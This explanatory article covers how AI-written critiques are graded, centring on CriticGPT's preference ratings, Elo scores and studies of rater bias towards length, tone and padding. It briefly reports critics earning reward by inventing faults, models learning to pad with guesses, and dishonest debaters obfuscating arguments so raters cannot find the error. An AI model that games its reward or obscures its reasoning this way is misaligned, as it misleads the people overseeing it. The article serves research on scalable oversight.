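# How to grade AI critiques when raters' preferences may not track accuracy

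## What a critique is and why someone has to grade it

A critique is a text that points out faults in a piece of work. Referees critique scientific manuscripts, programmers critique each other's code, and AI models now critique both, as well as summaries, arguments and mathematical proofs. A critic writes the critique and a rater judges it, and either can be a person or a model. Anyone who wants to compare two AI critics, or train a better one, needs raters. Developers often ask raters for a preference, which is an overall judgment that one critique is better than another. Preferences work as grades only if raters tend to prefer accurate critiques.

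Even someone who knows all the facts can find it hard to say which of two critiques is better. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example in which two critics review the same buggy program. One critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other raises two quibbles and contains no errors.

Which critique is better depends on what it is for. Someone deciding whether to put the program into use should want the critique with the serious bug, because one confirmed serious bug is enough to decide the question, and the false claim only adds the time it takes to check. For an author revising the program, the choice depends on how well the author knows the code. An experienced author can dismiss the false claim in a minute, while a beginner may rewrite something that worked. In either case, the critique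 with the two quibbles leaves the serious bug unfixed.

When a developer trains a model by rewarding a critique that finds a real bug but also makes a false claim, the reward reinforces both. Over thousands of examples, the model may learn to add guesses. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain invented bugs and trivia. They do not know which balance is best for training, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training, which they considered too expensive.

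### Counting what a critique gets right

A claim is one criticism of one aspect of the work, and most critiques contain several. A false claim reports a fault that the work does not have. A nitpick is a true claim about a fault too small to be worth the reader's time. Precision and recall describe a critic's accuracy. Precision is the share of the critic's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the work's real faults that the critic finds.

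Suppose the buggy program has five real faults. One is a serious bug that deletes the wrong file, and the other four are small, such as misleading variable names. The bug-finding critique contains two claims, one of them correct, so its precision is 50%. It identifies one of the five faults, so its recall is 20%. The quibbling critique contains two claims, both correct, so its precision is 100%. It identifies two of the five faults, so its recall is 40%.

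So the quibbling critique scores higher on both measures, though few people would prefer it. The result reverses if the grader counts only serious faults, because recall is then 100% for the bug-finding critique and zero for the other. Somebody therefore has to decide which faults matter before calculating precision and recall. Recall also requires a full list of the faults in the work, which nobody has for ordinary work.

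Meta-evaluation is the general name for this activity: the evaluation of critiques, and of the methods people use to grade them.

### Why developers build AI critics

Developers commonly train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. If the raters systematically miss some kind of error, the model can learn to produce answers that look good but contain that kind of error. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of people missing some of the bugs in a codebase and some of the factual errors in a long essay.

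By 2024, McAleese and colleagues thought that language models had passed the point where typical people could consistently evaluate their output without help. Later measurements mostly support this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked paid online workers to check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The workers were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. The answer key came from more careful human raters, so people could still check these sentences with enough effort, while the workers checked about 25 an hour. The workers also did better than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%) on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident.

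The same is now true of expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day, and the best agent got 49 right. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so hardly anyone could check all of the agent's work unaided.

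The volume of AI output matters as well as the difficulty of checking it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that aimed to double its code output with AI. By April 2026 each developer was merging 2.09 times as many code changes as before, so there were about twice as many to check.

The idea of training a model to point out faults to people goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), also from OpenAI, which drew on older proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI. The researchers trained language models on human-written critiques of short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. They then asked people to find as many faults as they could in a summary, with or without eight suggestions from the model. People with suggestions found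 about 50% more faults.

Readers with help might have listed more faults only because they accepted bad suggestions. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some writers produce summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw and record what it was. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers also judged the other faults readers listed, and considered 71% valid with help and 73% without, so the extra faults were about as valid as the rest. The result is fairly clear, but the task was easy, since a person can evaluate one of these summaries in about ten minutes. The largest increase was also in minor faults.

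Saunders and colleagues also raised a question that applies to every AI critic since. If a model can tell that an answer is poor, "can it also point out the flaw to a human?" To test this, they had a model write two answers, then chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw, and the other used the model's written critiques, after people had judged how valid and severe they were. On summaries, the model's own estimate picked the better answer more often, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The models seemed to detect problems that they did not put into words, though some of the gap may exist because a model could recognise a careless writer's style without identifying any particular fault. On two simpler tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the estimate.

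### The regress, and the reply to it

People need critics because they cannot reliably judge the work themselves, so they may not be able to judge the critics either. A second critic could check the first, but then somebody has to grade the second critic. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a good critique of poor work.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran into this problem. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to read mathematical proofs, list their faults and give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score came to an expert's, not on whether the listed faults existed, so the critic could invent faults in a flawed proof and still get the full reward. They added a second model to check whether each fault was real and whether it justified the score.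 The average quality of the critiques, as scored by this checking model, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The checking model was itself trained on critiques that mathematicians had graded by hand, so the grading still depended on human judgment.

The usual reply to the regress is that checking a fault is easier than finding one. In one test problem from Saunders and colleagues, a model has to assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause in a long formula is true. Someone looking for a mistake may have to go through all the clauses, but if a critic names one that fails, the rater only has to check the values of its three variables.

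In a more realistic case from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

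Saunders and colleagues put the argument in terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how hard they are to solve and to check. In a simplified notation, let V(x, y, c) = 1 if a person who sees task x, work y and critique c agrees that c identifies a real fault, and 0 otherwise. The work is acceptable if V(x, y, c) = 0 for every possible c. The critic searches for faults, and the person only evaluates V, one critique at a time. This works if people evaluate V correctly and the critic finds a c with V = 1 whenever one exists.

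*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives one measure of how much easier checking is than answering directly. In its experiment, 32 graduates worked through multiple-choice questions in stages. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66.3% among those who answered directly, 82.5% among those who first compared two earlier answers, and 90.6% among those who also saw two critiques of those answers.

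Part of that gain comes from having more people's work to draw on. A majority vote among direct answers, with the same total effort, already reached 81.8%, and a vote among critiques reached 86.6%. On an English reading test, the last stage scored about the same as a vote among critiques (60.9% against 60.8%). Results were uneven when AI models wrote the earlier stages, and the small models in the study gained little from critiquing their own critiques. The experiments support the reply only indirectly, because participants were answering the original questions and nobody measured whether they could tell a true claim in a critique from a false one.

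The reply fails when a claim is too obscure for the rater to check. McAleese and colleagues expect this with free-form critiques of code, where a claim may concern a library the rater has never used, leaving the rater little to go on except trust. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. When the model was wrong, they adopted its answer more than half the time. Jain and colleagues found that people checking facts relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and less so when they saw only search results and quotations. Both experiments concern answers and verdicts, not critiques, but a rater facing an obscure claim is in much the same position. The results suggest that a critique is easier to grade well if it comes with evidence the rater can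 look at.

It also fails when the critic leaves something out. A rater who does not know about the serious bug has every reason to grade the quibbling critique highly, because both of its claims check out and nothing in the text hints at an omission. Checking those claims more carefully would not reveal the missing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss a harder version of the problem, the obfuscated argument, which turned up in earlier debate experiments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent can know there is a mistake but be unable to locate it, so the rater never gets a narrow claim to check.

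### Peer review as an older case

Scientific journals have long faced this regress. A referee's report is a critique, which editors request because they can't judge every manuscript in detail. They then have to judge the report. Editors and authors have been rating these reports for decades, making peer review the largest body of experience with what raters of critiques reward.

Research on AI reviewers has taken over many of the same methods. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of that research, consider ratings by human experts the most direct way to capture whether a review is helpful or insightful. They also find such ratings expensive and prone to bias and disagreement. One early pilot study they describe had ten participants rate reviews for helpfulness, and the model GPT-4 and human reviewers got the same average score. That says nothing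 about how many of the claims were true. (The survey also uses the word "meta-review", which in peer review means a summary of several reviews for whoever decides on the paper. It is not a grade for the reviews.)

The comparison with AI critics is weak in several ways. Referees assess novelty and importance as well as faults, and two competent people can disagree on those questions without either making a false claim. A programmer can often run the code to see whether a reported bug exists, but there is rarely such a quick way to check a fault reported in a manuscript. Authors who rate the reviews of their own papers have a stake in the verdict. Editors and referees also come from the same profession and have roughly similar abilities, whereas an AI critic may know far more than the person grading it.

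The biggest difference is probably how the ratings are used. An editor who likes long reports has a limited effect on how referees write. But if a developer trains a critic on ratings from people who also like length, the training will probably make everything the model writes longer, whether or not the extra claims are true.

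## Asking raters which critique is better

The usual way to collect ratings is to show a rater several critiques of the same work and ask which is best. OpenAI did this over several months for CriticGPT, a code critic it built from GPT-4 and presented in June 2024. The model is long out of date but still a good example, because McAleese and colleagues published the rating form, the training steps and several results that cast doubt on using preferences to grade critiques.

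### Collecting the comparisons

CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on them. In one example, the question is a request for a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code in the answer checks whether the file's path starts with that name, and CriticGPT points out that a file in a folder with a similar name would also pass.

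Almost all the questions and answers came from ChatGPT's training data, and the researchers kept answers that were at least half Python. Many of these answers had no serious bug, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add one, a step they call tampering. A contractor inserted a subtle bug, then described it as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the code three times to confirm that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

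The same contractor then saw four critiques of the tampered code side by side, three written by models and one the contractor's own description of the bug. The critiques were anonymous, but contractors presumably recognised their own words, and they typically rated their own critique higher than independent raters did. (When the researchers later compared finished critics, nobody rated their own work.) Length may also have revealed the source. In the training data that included human critiques, these averaged 126 tokens, or word fragments, while the models' critiques averaged 310.

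The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

- Did it point out the known bug, whose description appeared just above?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem, meaning a false claim?
- How concise was it?
- Overall, how good was it relative to the others?

Contractors also explained their scores in writing, and a more experienced reviewer checked some of the tasks, typically about one in seven.

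The questions about nitpicks and fake problems ask only whether there is at least one. A critique with one false claim can therefore get the same score as a critique with five, and nobody can calculate precision from the answers. For the overall score, OpenAI told raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. CriticGPT's results therefore show what raters preferred under those instructions, not what programmers would prefer without them. Whatever the instructions are, raters can't mark down a false claim if they can't tell that it is false.

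### From scores to win rates and Elo

McAleese and colleagues compared scores only within a set of four critiques, because people rate more consistently within a set than across sets. The critique with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each. A critic's win rate against another critic is the share of their comparisons it wins.

To put several critics on one scale, the researchers converted win rates into Elo scores, a system best known from chess. Each critic gets a number R, and the numbers are chosen to fit all the comparisons as closely as possible under this formula:

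P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If critic A is 100 points above critic B, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so the predicted win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. The formula can also convert a win rate into a lead, with 62.8% corresponding to 91 points and 80% to 241.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a single scale works only if raters' preferences put the critics in a consistent order. If raters prefer critic A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. That could happen when critics have different strengths, such as when one is brief and accurate and another is thorough but often wrong.

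The researchers also used the same ratings to train a reward model to predict how raters would rank critiques overall. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored higher. Raters' answers about nitpicks and fake problems could influence the critic only through the overall score, so training discouraged false claims only to the extent that raters noticed them and rated critiques lower for them.

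### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on tampered code and 62.8% of the time on naturally occurring bugs, which an earlier contractor had found in ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1% for the second figure. The more common 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still clearly above half.

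CriticGPT's Elo lead over the same pool of people was more than twice as large on tampered code as on code with natural bugs. Part of the reason is probably that CriticGPT had trained mostly on tampered code and learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare there. The natural bugs were also easier for people, since a person had already caught every one of them. Neither set is a neutral sample of the bugs that models produce, and an Elo score is hard to interpret without knowing which works the critics reviewed.

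The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique, and could run the code and look things up. Even so, both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model with a suitable prompt caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people made fewer comments, and secondarily because they didn't know particular libraries well enough and some bugs were very hard to find. They add that some people could surely have beaten the models of the time.

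The models' critiques also contained many more nitpicks and false claims than the human ones, although CriticGPT's had fewer than ChatGPT's. In another test, contractors revised CriticGPT's critiques. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones. The revised critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer nitpicks and false claims, though still more than critiques people wrote alone.

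Raters preferred these teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, slightly less than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. If preferences tracked accuracy closely, the teams should have done better than CriticGPT. The intervals overlap, and the figures don't come from a direct comparison of the two, so they don't show that raters liked the false claims. But there is no sign that raters rewarded the teams for removing those claims, even though raters had instructions to favour accuracy.

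These figures are easy to misread in summaries. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also gives a figure of 63%, but for CriticGPT against ChatGPT (62.7% in the full paper). It says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That 60% is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, so OpenAI is presenting a preference as a measure of performance. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check scientific code, notes that CriticGPT's headline result is a preference or a comparison between critiques. It reports a false-positive rate with every recall figure of its own, so readers can see whether catching more errors also meant raising more false alarms.

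One test of CriticGPT did not depend on preferences between critiques. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT was clearly finding some real problems, but the comparison overstates how much it helped. The 24% appears to cover only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a critique can also lead a rater to lower a rating wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing false claims.

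### Raters agree more when they know about a bug

McAleese and colleagues also checked how often two contractors who had seen the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. The contractors often disagreed on ordinary low-rated answers, which came with no description of a bug, but agreed much more on tampered code when they had a description of the inserted bug. Of the separate questions on the form, they agreed most on whether a critique had caught the known bug, and less on nitpicks and missed problems.

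This is probably the most important finding about CriticGPT for anyone hoping to grade critics by preference. Without a description of the bug, a rater has to review the code, work out what is wrong with it, and check every claim in four critiques. Few people will do all of that, and those who do may still miss the worst bug. With a description, much of the job is reading each critique to see whether it mentions the known bug.

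The contrast may look sharper than it is. The researchers broke ties at random, so two contractors who both considered a pair equally good would count as agreeing only half the time. If there were more ties on the ordinary answers, that alone would lower their agreement. Inserted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones, so it mattered more whether a critique caught them. Raters might therefore have agreed more on the tampered code even without a description. The description also covers only one bug, so if a critique makes four claims and one concerns that bug, the rater has to judge the other three without help.

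Low agreement between raters seems to have hurt training. Critics trained only on comparisons from unmodified code did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, and the researchers suspect that disagreement between raters produced a poorer reward model. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main results, because GPT-4 did the grading instead of people and the researchers didn't vary agreement by itself. Unmodified code also gives a critic fewer serious bugs to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

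That shortage of serious bugs is one of four reasons McAleese and colleagues give for not simply collecting preferences on unmodified answers. Another is that style affects preferences and may make a model's critiques look better than they are. They also expected contractors to struggle with obscure claims and to overlook important problems that a critique left out. Tampering helps most with omissions, because the rater knows at least one problem that a good critique should mention. It helps much less with style, because if two critiques both catch the known bug, the rater still has to choose between them on everything else. Planted errors can also be used to test critics directly, without collecting preferences.

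### More bugs or fewer false claims

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false claims, so a developer has to choose a balance. Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT more cautious. Without further help, it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also be less comprehensive on natural bugs.

The researchers added a search step to control this balance, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It forces the model to quote a passage of the code, and samples four versions of what follows. The reward model scores all four, and the search keeps the best two. Each of these then has to quote and discuss another passage, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the search returns the one with the highest total:

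total = reward model's score + λ × number of passages quoted

The number λ sets the weight the search gives to length. Suppose one candidate has a reward score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another has a score of 1.4 and quotes five. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, and the search returns the shorter critique. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, and it returns the longer one. The reward model limits padding because an extra comment lowers the total if it reduces the score by more than λ.

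By changing λ, a developer can make the same critic more thorough or more careful without retraining it. The researchers tried four settings, which averaged about two to five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four by default. This choice was fairly arbitrary because the best balance isn't known, and the same model might have had a preference rate other than 62.8% with a different λ.

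The search uses the reward model a second time. If raters overlook some kind of false claim, the reward model probably won't penalize it either, and searching through 28 candidates creates more chances to select a critique that contains one.

### Choosing the correct program

McAleese and colleagues mostly assumed that if critics help people catch more problems, people will judge the work more accurately, but they tested this directly on competition programming problems, where automatic tests show whether a program is correct. Contractors saw two programs for the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a model's critique of each. They had twenty minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code.

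The critiques improved people's accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage. They had to sample many programs to get convincing pairs on problems this hard, whereas the critic had one attempt at each program. The critic was also an early version that did not use the search.

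So the experiment provides little evidence about what critics can do today. It is more useful as a check on the grading method, because it doesn't measure whether people like a critique. A critique could win every comparison and still leave its reader unable to tell which program works. No question on the rating form would reveal this, because raters judged the critiques but never had to use them to make a decision.

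### Critics since CriticGPT

By the end of 2025 OpenAI had a very different critic in use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run the code. They write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for deployment. (Maja Trębacz had devised CriticGPT's search method.) The new reviewer gives up some recall for precision, on the grounds that programmers will stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. A comment should appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

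P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about a possible bug is then worth making if it is more than about 21% likely to be right. A comment that saves one minute by catching a typo is not worth making even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes five. CriticGPT's raters had to weigh factors like these in their heads and express the result as one number from 1 to 7.

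Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive checks when a critic is used only to grade a model's code during training, since no programmer has to read the false alarms. They also changed what their human evaluators record. The results show how often comments were incorrect, how often they were high-impact, and how many were made per code change, but they don't include an overall preference. After release, programmers could express preferences by reacting to the reviewer's comments. More than 80% of these reactions were positive, but that figure covers only the comments people chose to react to.

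Other developers still use human feedback but ask people for different kinds. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA recruited more than 7,000 people to write feedback on AI answers, and trained a model to imitate it. Three to five people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the three whose helpfulness ratings agreed most closely, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. The raters didn't have to choose between critiques, but a model that imitates their feedback will also tend to miss what they miss. *EnGRICH* (2026) combines a small number of human-written critiques with a larger set of preferences between answers, because written critiques are expensive to collect. In *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), programmers give AI code reviews a thumbs up or down. Another model then scores the quality of the programmers' feedback from 0 to 5 and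 rewrites it as training data for an AI judge.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids human ratings, arguing that reliance on human annotation keeps critics like CriticGPT from scaling. It trains its critic by testing whether another model's program works after it is revised using the critique. This method requires work that a computer can test, which rules out most essays and scientific papers.

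For scientific papers, developers have little besides preferences to rely on, and one attempt to train on them went wrong. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) used people's votes between pairs of reviews to estimate how much each of nine features contributed to a win. The features included criticism, suggestions, and a measure of how much of the manuscript's wording the review repeats. Repeated wording received 8.67 of about 9 points of weight. Suggestions received 0.16, and criticism received 0.01, the minimum the researchers set for every feature. In one version of the analysis that allowed negative weights, criticism's weight was negative.

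The researchers trained one critic on these weights, which came from people's votes, and another on equal weights for all nine features. The first wrote reviews that were too long, repetitive and hard to follow, and the researchers judged the second better. There were only 130 votes, and the weight on repeated wording partly reflects scale, because reviews score low on that measure. The researchers also relied on their own impression of the two critics, without a blind comparison. Still, a developer who looked only at the reward would have picked the worse critic.

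Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, made a more careful comparison. They trained one critic on which critiques an AI judge preferred, and another on whether an AI judge found that a model's answers improved after the model read the critique. Human raters then compared the second critic with three others on 200 answers, looking first at the critiques and then at the resulting revised answers. The table gives the second critic's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

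| Opponent | Critiques | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same model without critic training | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| Same model trained on preferences between critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |
| Larger model without critic training | +50.5 | +19.5 |

The three opponents are far apart when judged by their critiques, with the preference-trained one easily the best, but they are nearly equal when judged by the revised answers. Yu and colleagues found that the preference-trained critic wrote richer and more thorough critiques, but with vaguer suggestions and occasional false claims.

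The raters judged the revised answers by preference too, but the critic trained on revisions also did best on tests with known answers. On a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, revised answers were correct 25.4% of the time with critiques from the untrained model, 21.9% with the preference-trained critic and 32.3% with the critic trained on revisions. On easier school problems, the figures were 58.1%, 60.8% and 71.0%.

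## What raters reward besides accuracy

Preferences seem to push critics towards longer and richer text, as they did with REMOR and with Yu and colleagues' preference-trained critic. Raters may have good reason to like long critiques, since describing more faults usually takes more words. But they may also like length for its own sake, and perhaps a confident tone or a long list of small objections. Counting wins can't separate these explanations, because the features occur together in ordinary critiques. Separating them requires changing one feature while keeping the rest the same.

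### Padding reviews

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment of this kind in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*. They picked ten papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and chose one review of each at random. They wrote a longer version of each review by hand, taking care to add nothing useful. They repeated the heading of a text box as its opening sentence, copied the summary into other sections, wrote out the answers to the form's multiple-choice questions, or pasted in the paper's abstract. The originals averaged 268 words and the padded versions 755.

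The evaluators were 458 volunteers who knew the paper's subject area. Of these, 334 had reviewed other papers for the conference, and 124 had been meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of many papers. Each volunteer received one of the ten papers and, at random, either the original or the padded review. They knew the study was about how people evaluate reviews, but not that it concerned length.

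On a scale from 1 to 7, the originals scored 3.73 on average and the padded versions 4.29. Goldberg and colleagues summarise the difference with a statistic they call τ (the Greek letter tau). For each paper, they paired every score of the padded version with every score of the original, which gave more than 500 pairs per paper. Then:

τ = (pairs in which the padded version scored higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

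Suppose three people score the original review 3, 4 and 4, and three others score the padded version 3, 4 and 5. Of the nine possible pairs, the padded version wins four and ties three. Counting each tie as half a win gives τ = 5.5/9, or 0.61. If padding made no difference, τ would be about 0.5. In the trial it was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69), so a padded review had about a 64% chance of outscoring the original, with ties counted as half. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the "padded" and "original" labels among each paper's evaluators 20,000 times, and a difference this large almost never appeared.

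Evaluators also answered four narrower questions on a five-point scale, and padding raised the scores on all of them.

| Question | Chance that the padded version scores higher | Difference in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 64% | 0.56 |
| Covers all the required aspects | 71% | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 60% | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations well | 59% | 0.31 |
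| Shows understanding of the paper | 57% | 0.25 |

Padding had its largest effect on ratings of coverage, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Some evaluators probably judged coverage partly by how full the text boxes looked. Pasting in the abstract may also have helped because it repeats the manuscript's wording, which the votes behind REMOR favoured.

The trial has limits. None of the evaluators had reviewed the paper themselves, because the original reviewers would have recognised the altered text. The evaluators had the paper, but someone who had already worked through it might notice repetition in a review more quickly. The scores had no consequences, so evaluators may have taken less care than they would over a real decision. The trial also used only ten reviews, all roughly tripled in length, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding a sentence or two.

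The 64% isn't quite a win rate either, because no evaluator saw both versions. If they had, the padding might have been obvious, and some would have marked it down. But raters who compare critiques by different critics don't see the unpadded version of a padded critique, so they are more like the evaluators in the trial.

### When longer critiques are better

Some evidence points the other way. Maddi and Miotti (2024), in *On The Peer Review Reports*, matched 57,482 published articles with the length of a referee's report on each, using word counts from Publons, a website where referees record their work. Among reports of 947 words or more, greater length was associated with more citations for the article. They attribute this to referees asking for many changes in long reports, which makes the article better.

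The size of the effect is uncertain. *On the peer review reports* (Maddi and Miotti, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, compares nine statistical models that control for the journal's impact, the discipline, the year, funding and a few other factors. Eight show a positive link between a report's length and citations, though the evidence is weak in two of them. In the four models that predict raw citation counts, doubling a report's length is associated with about 3% to 19% more citations.

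Maddi and Miotti are cautious about this result. Referees choose which reports to record on Publons and may choose their best. Open-access articles made up 43% of the Publons sample but only 29% of the wider literature. All the articles in the data were accepted, so the analysis doesn't cover long reports on papers that journals rejected. Referees may also write more about papers they find promising, in which case the papers' promise, not the reports, would explain the citations. Citations also measure attention as well as quality.

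Even taken at face value, the result hardly conflicts with the padding trial. The reports behind the result were not padded, so extra words usually came with extra content. The lengths also differ. Only about 9% of the reports in the earlier version had more than 1,000 words, while even the padded NeurIPS reviews had 600 to 850.

A critique's length can be informative and still mislead raters. Among ordinary referee reports, the longer ones probably do raise more real faults, so a hurried rater who goes by length will do better than one who guesses. But going by length fails when a critic can earn a higher grade by adding words, as any model trained on preferences can. Even without deliberate padding, longer AI critiques such as CriticGPT's report more real bugs and more invented ones, and a rater who goes by length rewards both.

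### Harsh critics

The best-known experiment on harshness is *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983) by the psychologist Teresa Amabile. According to The Dish (2014), a blog, Amabile took two book reviews by the same New York Times reviewer and edited each into a positive and a negative version. Fifty-five students who read excerpts thought the negative reviewer was smarter and more competent, but also less warm and more cruel. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, Amabile also used unedited reviews. Negative reviewers seemed more intelligent even when independent judges thought the positive review had better content and more force.

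The students judged the reviewer, however, and not the review. Someone can think a critic clever without believing what the critic says.

Later work on credibility mostly found the opposite. *Are Critics More Credible?* (Kim and Goodman, 2023) reports twelve studies of product reviews. In one, students rated a blender's one-star reviewer less credible than its five-star reviewer (3.60 against 4.31). Kim and Goodman think this happens because people expect product reviews to be positive and distrust a reviewer who breaks the pattern. To test this, they compared products that people expect to like with services that people expect to complain about. For batteries and chocolates, negative reviewers scored 3.94 and positive ones 4.61. For public parking and the vehicle licensing office, the scores were almost equal, at 4.21 and 4.24.

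Readers expect a critique to point out faults, so critiques are probably closer to the licensing office case than to the chocolates case. If Kim and Goodman are right, a harsh critic would lose little credibility but wouldn't necessarily gain any. Amabile's result may have a separate cause. *You want to appear competent?* (2009) found that negative information about warmth can raise people's opinion of competence, and that negative information about competence can raise their opinion of warmth, though the participants judged groups, not critics.

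Goldberg and colleagues also collected ratings of thousands of unaltered NeurIPS reviews, which provide some direct evidence about critiques. Authors clearly preferred reviews that recommended accepting their paper over those that recommended rejecting it, but raters who had not written the paper did not strongly favour either kind. This is only a correlation, and a polite review can recommend rejection. Still, it gives little reason to think that disinterested raters favour harsh critics by much.

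Another reason harshness is hard to study is that an accurate critique of bad work has to be negative. If most of the works in a test are poor, a rater who prefers the harsher critique will often pick the more accurate one. The bias would show up only on good work.

### Confident critics

The main evidence on confidence concerns AI answers in general. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers authoritative and others cautious and uncertain. Paid online workers marked the errors, and the researchers marked a subset more carefully. The models are long obsolete, but the experiment was mainly about the human raters.

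The workers missed many factual errors, more when the answer sounded assertive and fewer when it sounded hesitant. Tone reversed their comparison of cautious and ordinary answers. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers, but the workers thought those answers contained more.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, but good answers may also seem more assertive to people.

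In another test, they showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Workers marked more factual errors in it, even though being off-topic doesn't make an answer's statements false, probably because a poor overall impression affected their other judgments. Similarly, evaluators in the padding trial thought the padded reviews were better supported, although the padding contained no evidence. These results suggest that overall impressions can still affect raters' answers about false claims when a form asks about them separately from overall quality, as OpenAI's form for CriticGPT did.

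None of these experiments changed the confidence of a critique while keeping its claims the same, so we can only guess how strong the effect is for critiques. It might well be as strong as in the experiments, because many claims in a critique are hard to check and tone is easy to notice. It could also be weaker, because people who read critiques are looking for mistakes.

A critic that writes "this will fail" about one bug and "this might fail" about another gives the programmer some idea of which to check first. If raters do favour confident critiques, they will get some grades wrong, and training on preferences that penalise "might" would also teach the critic to drop this distinction.

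### Nitpicks at a large conference

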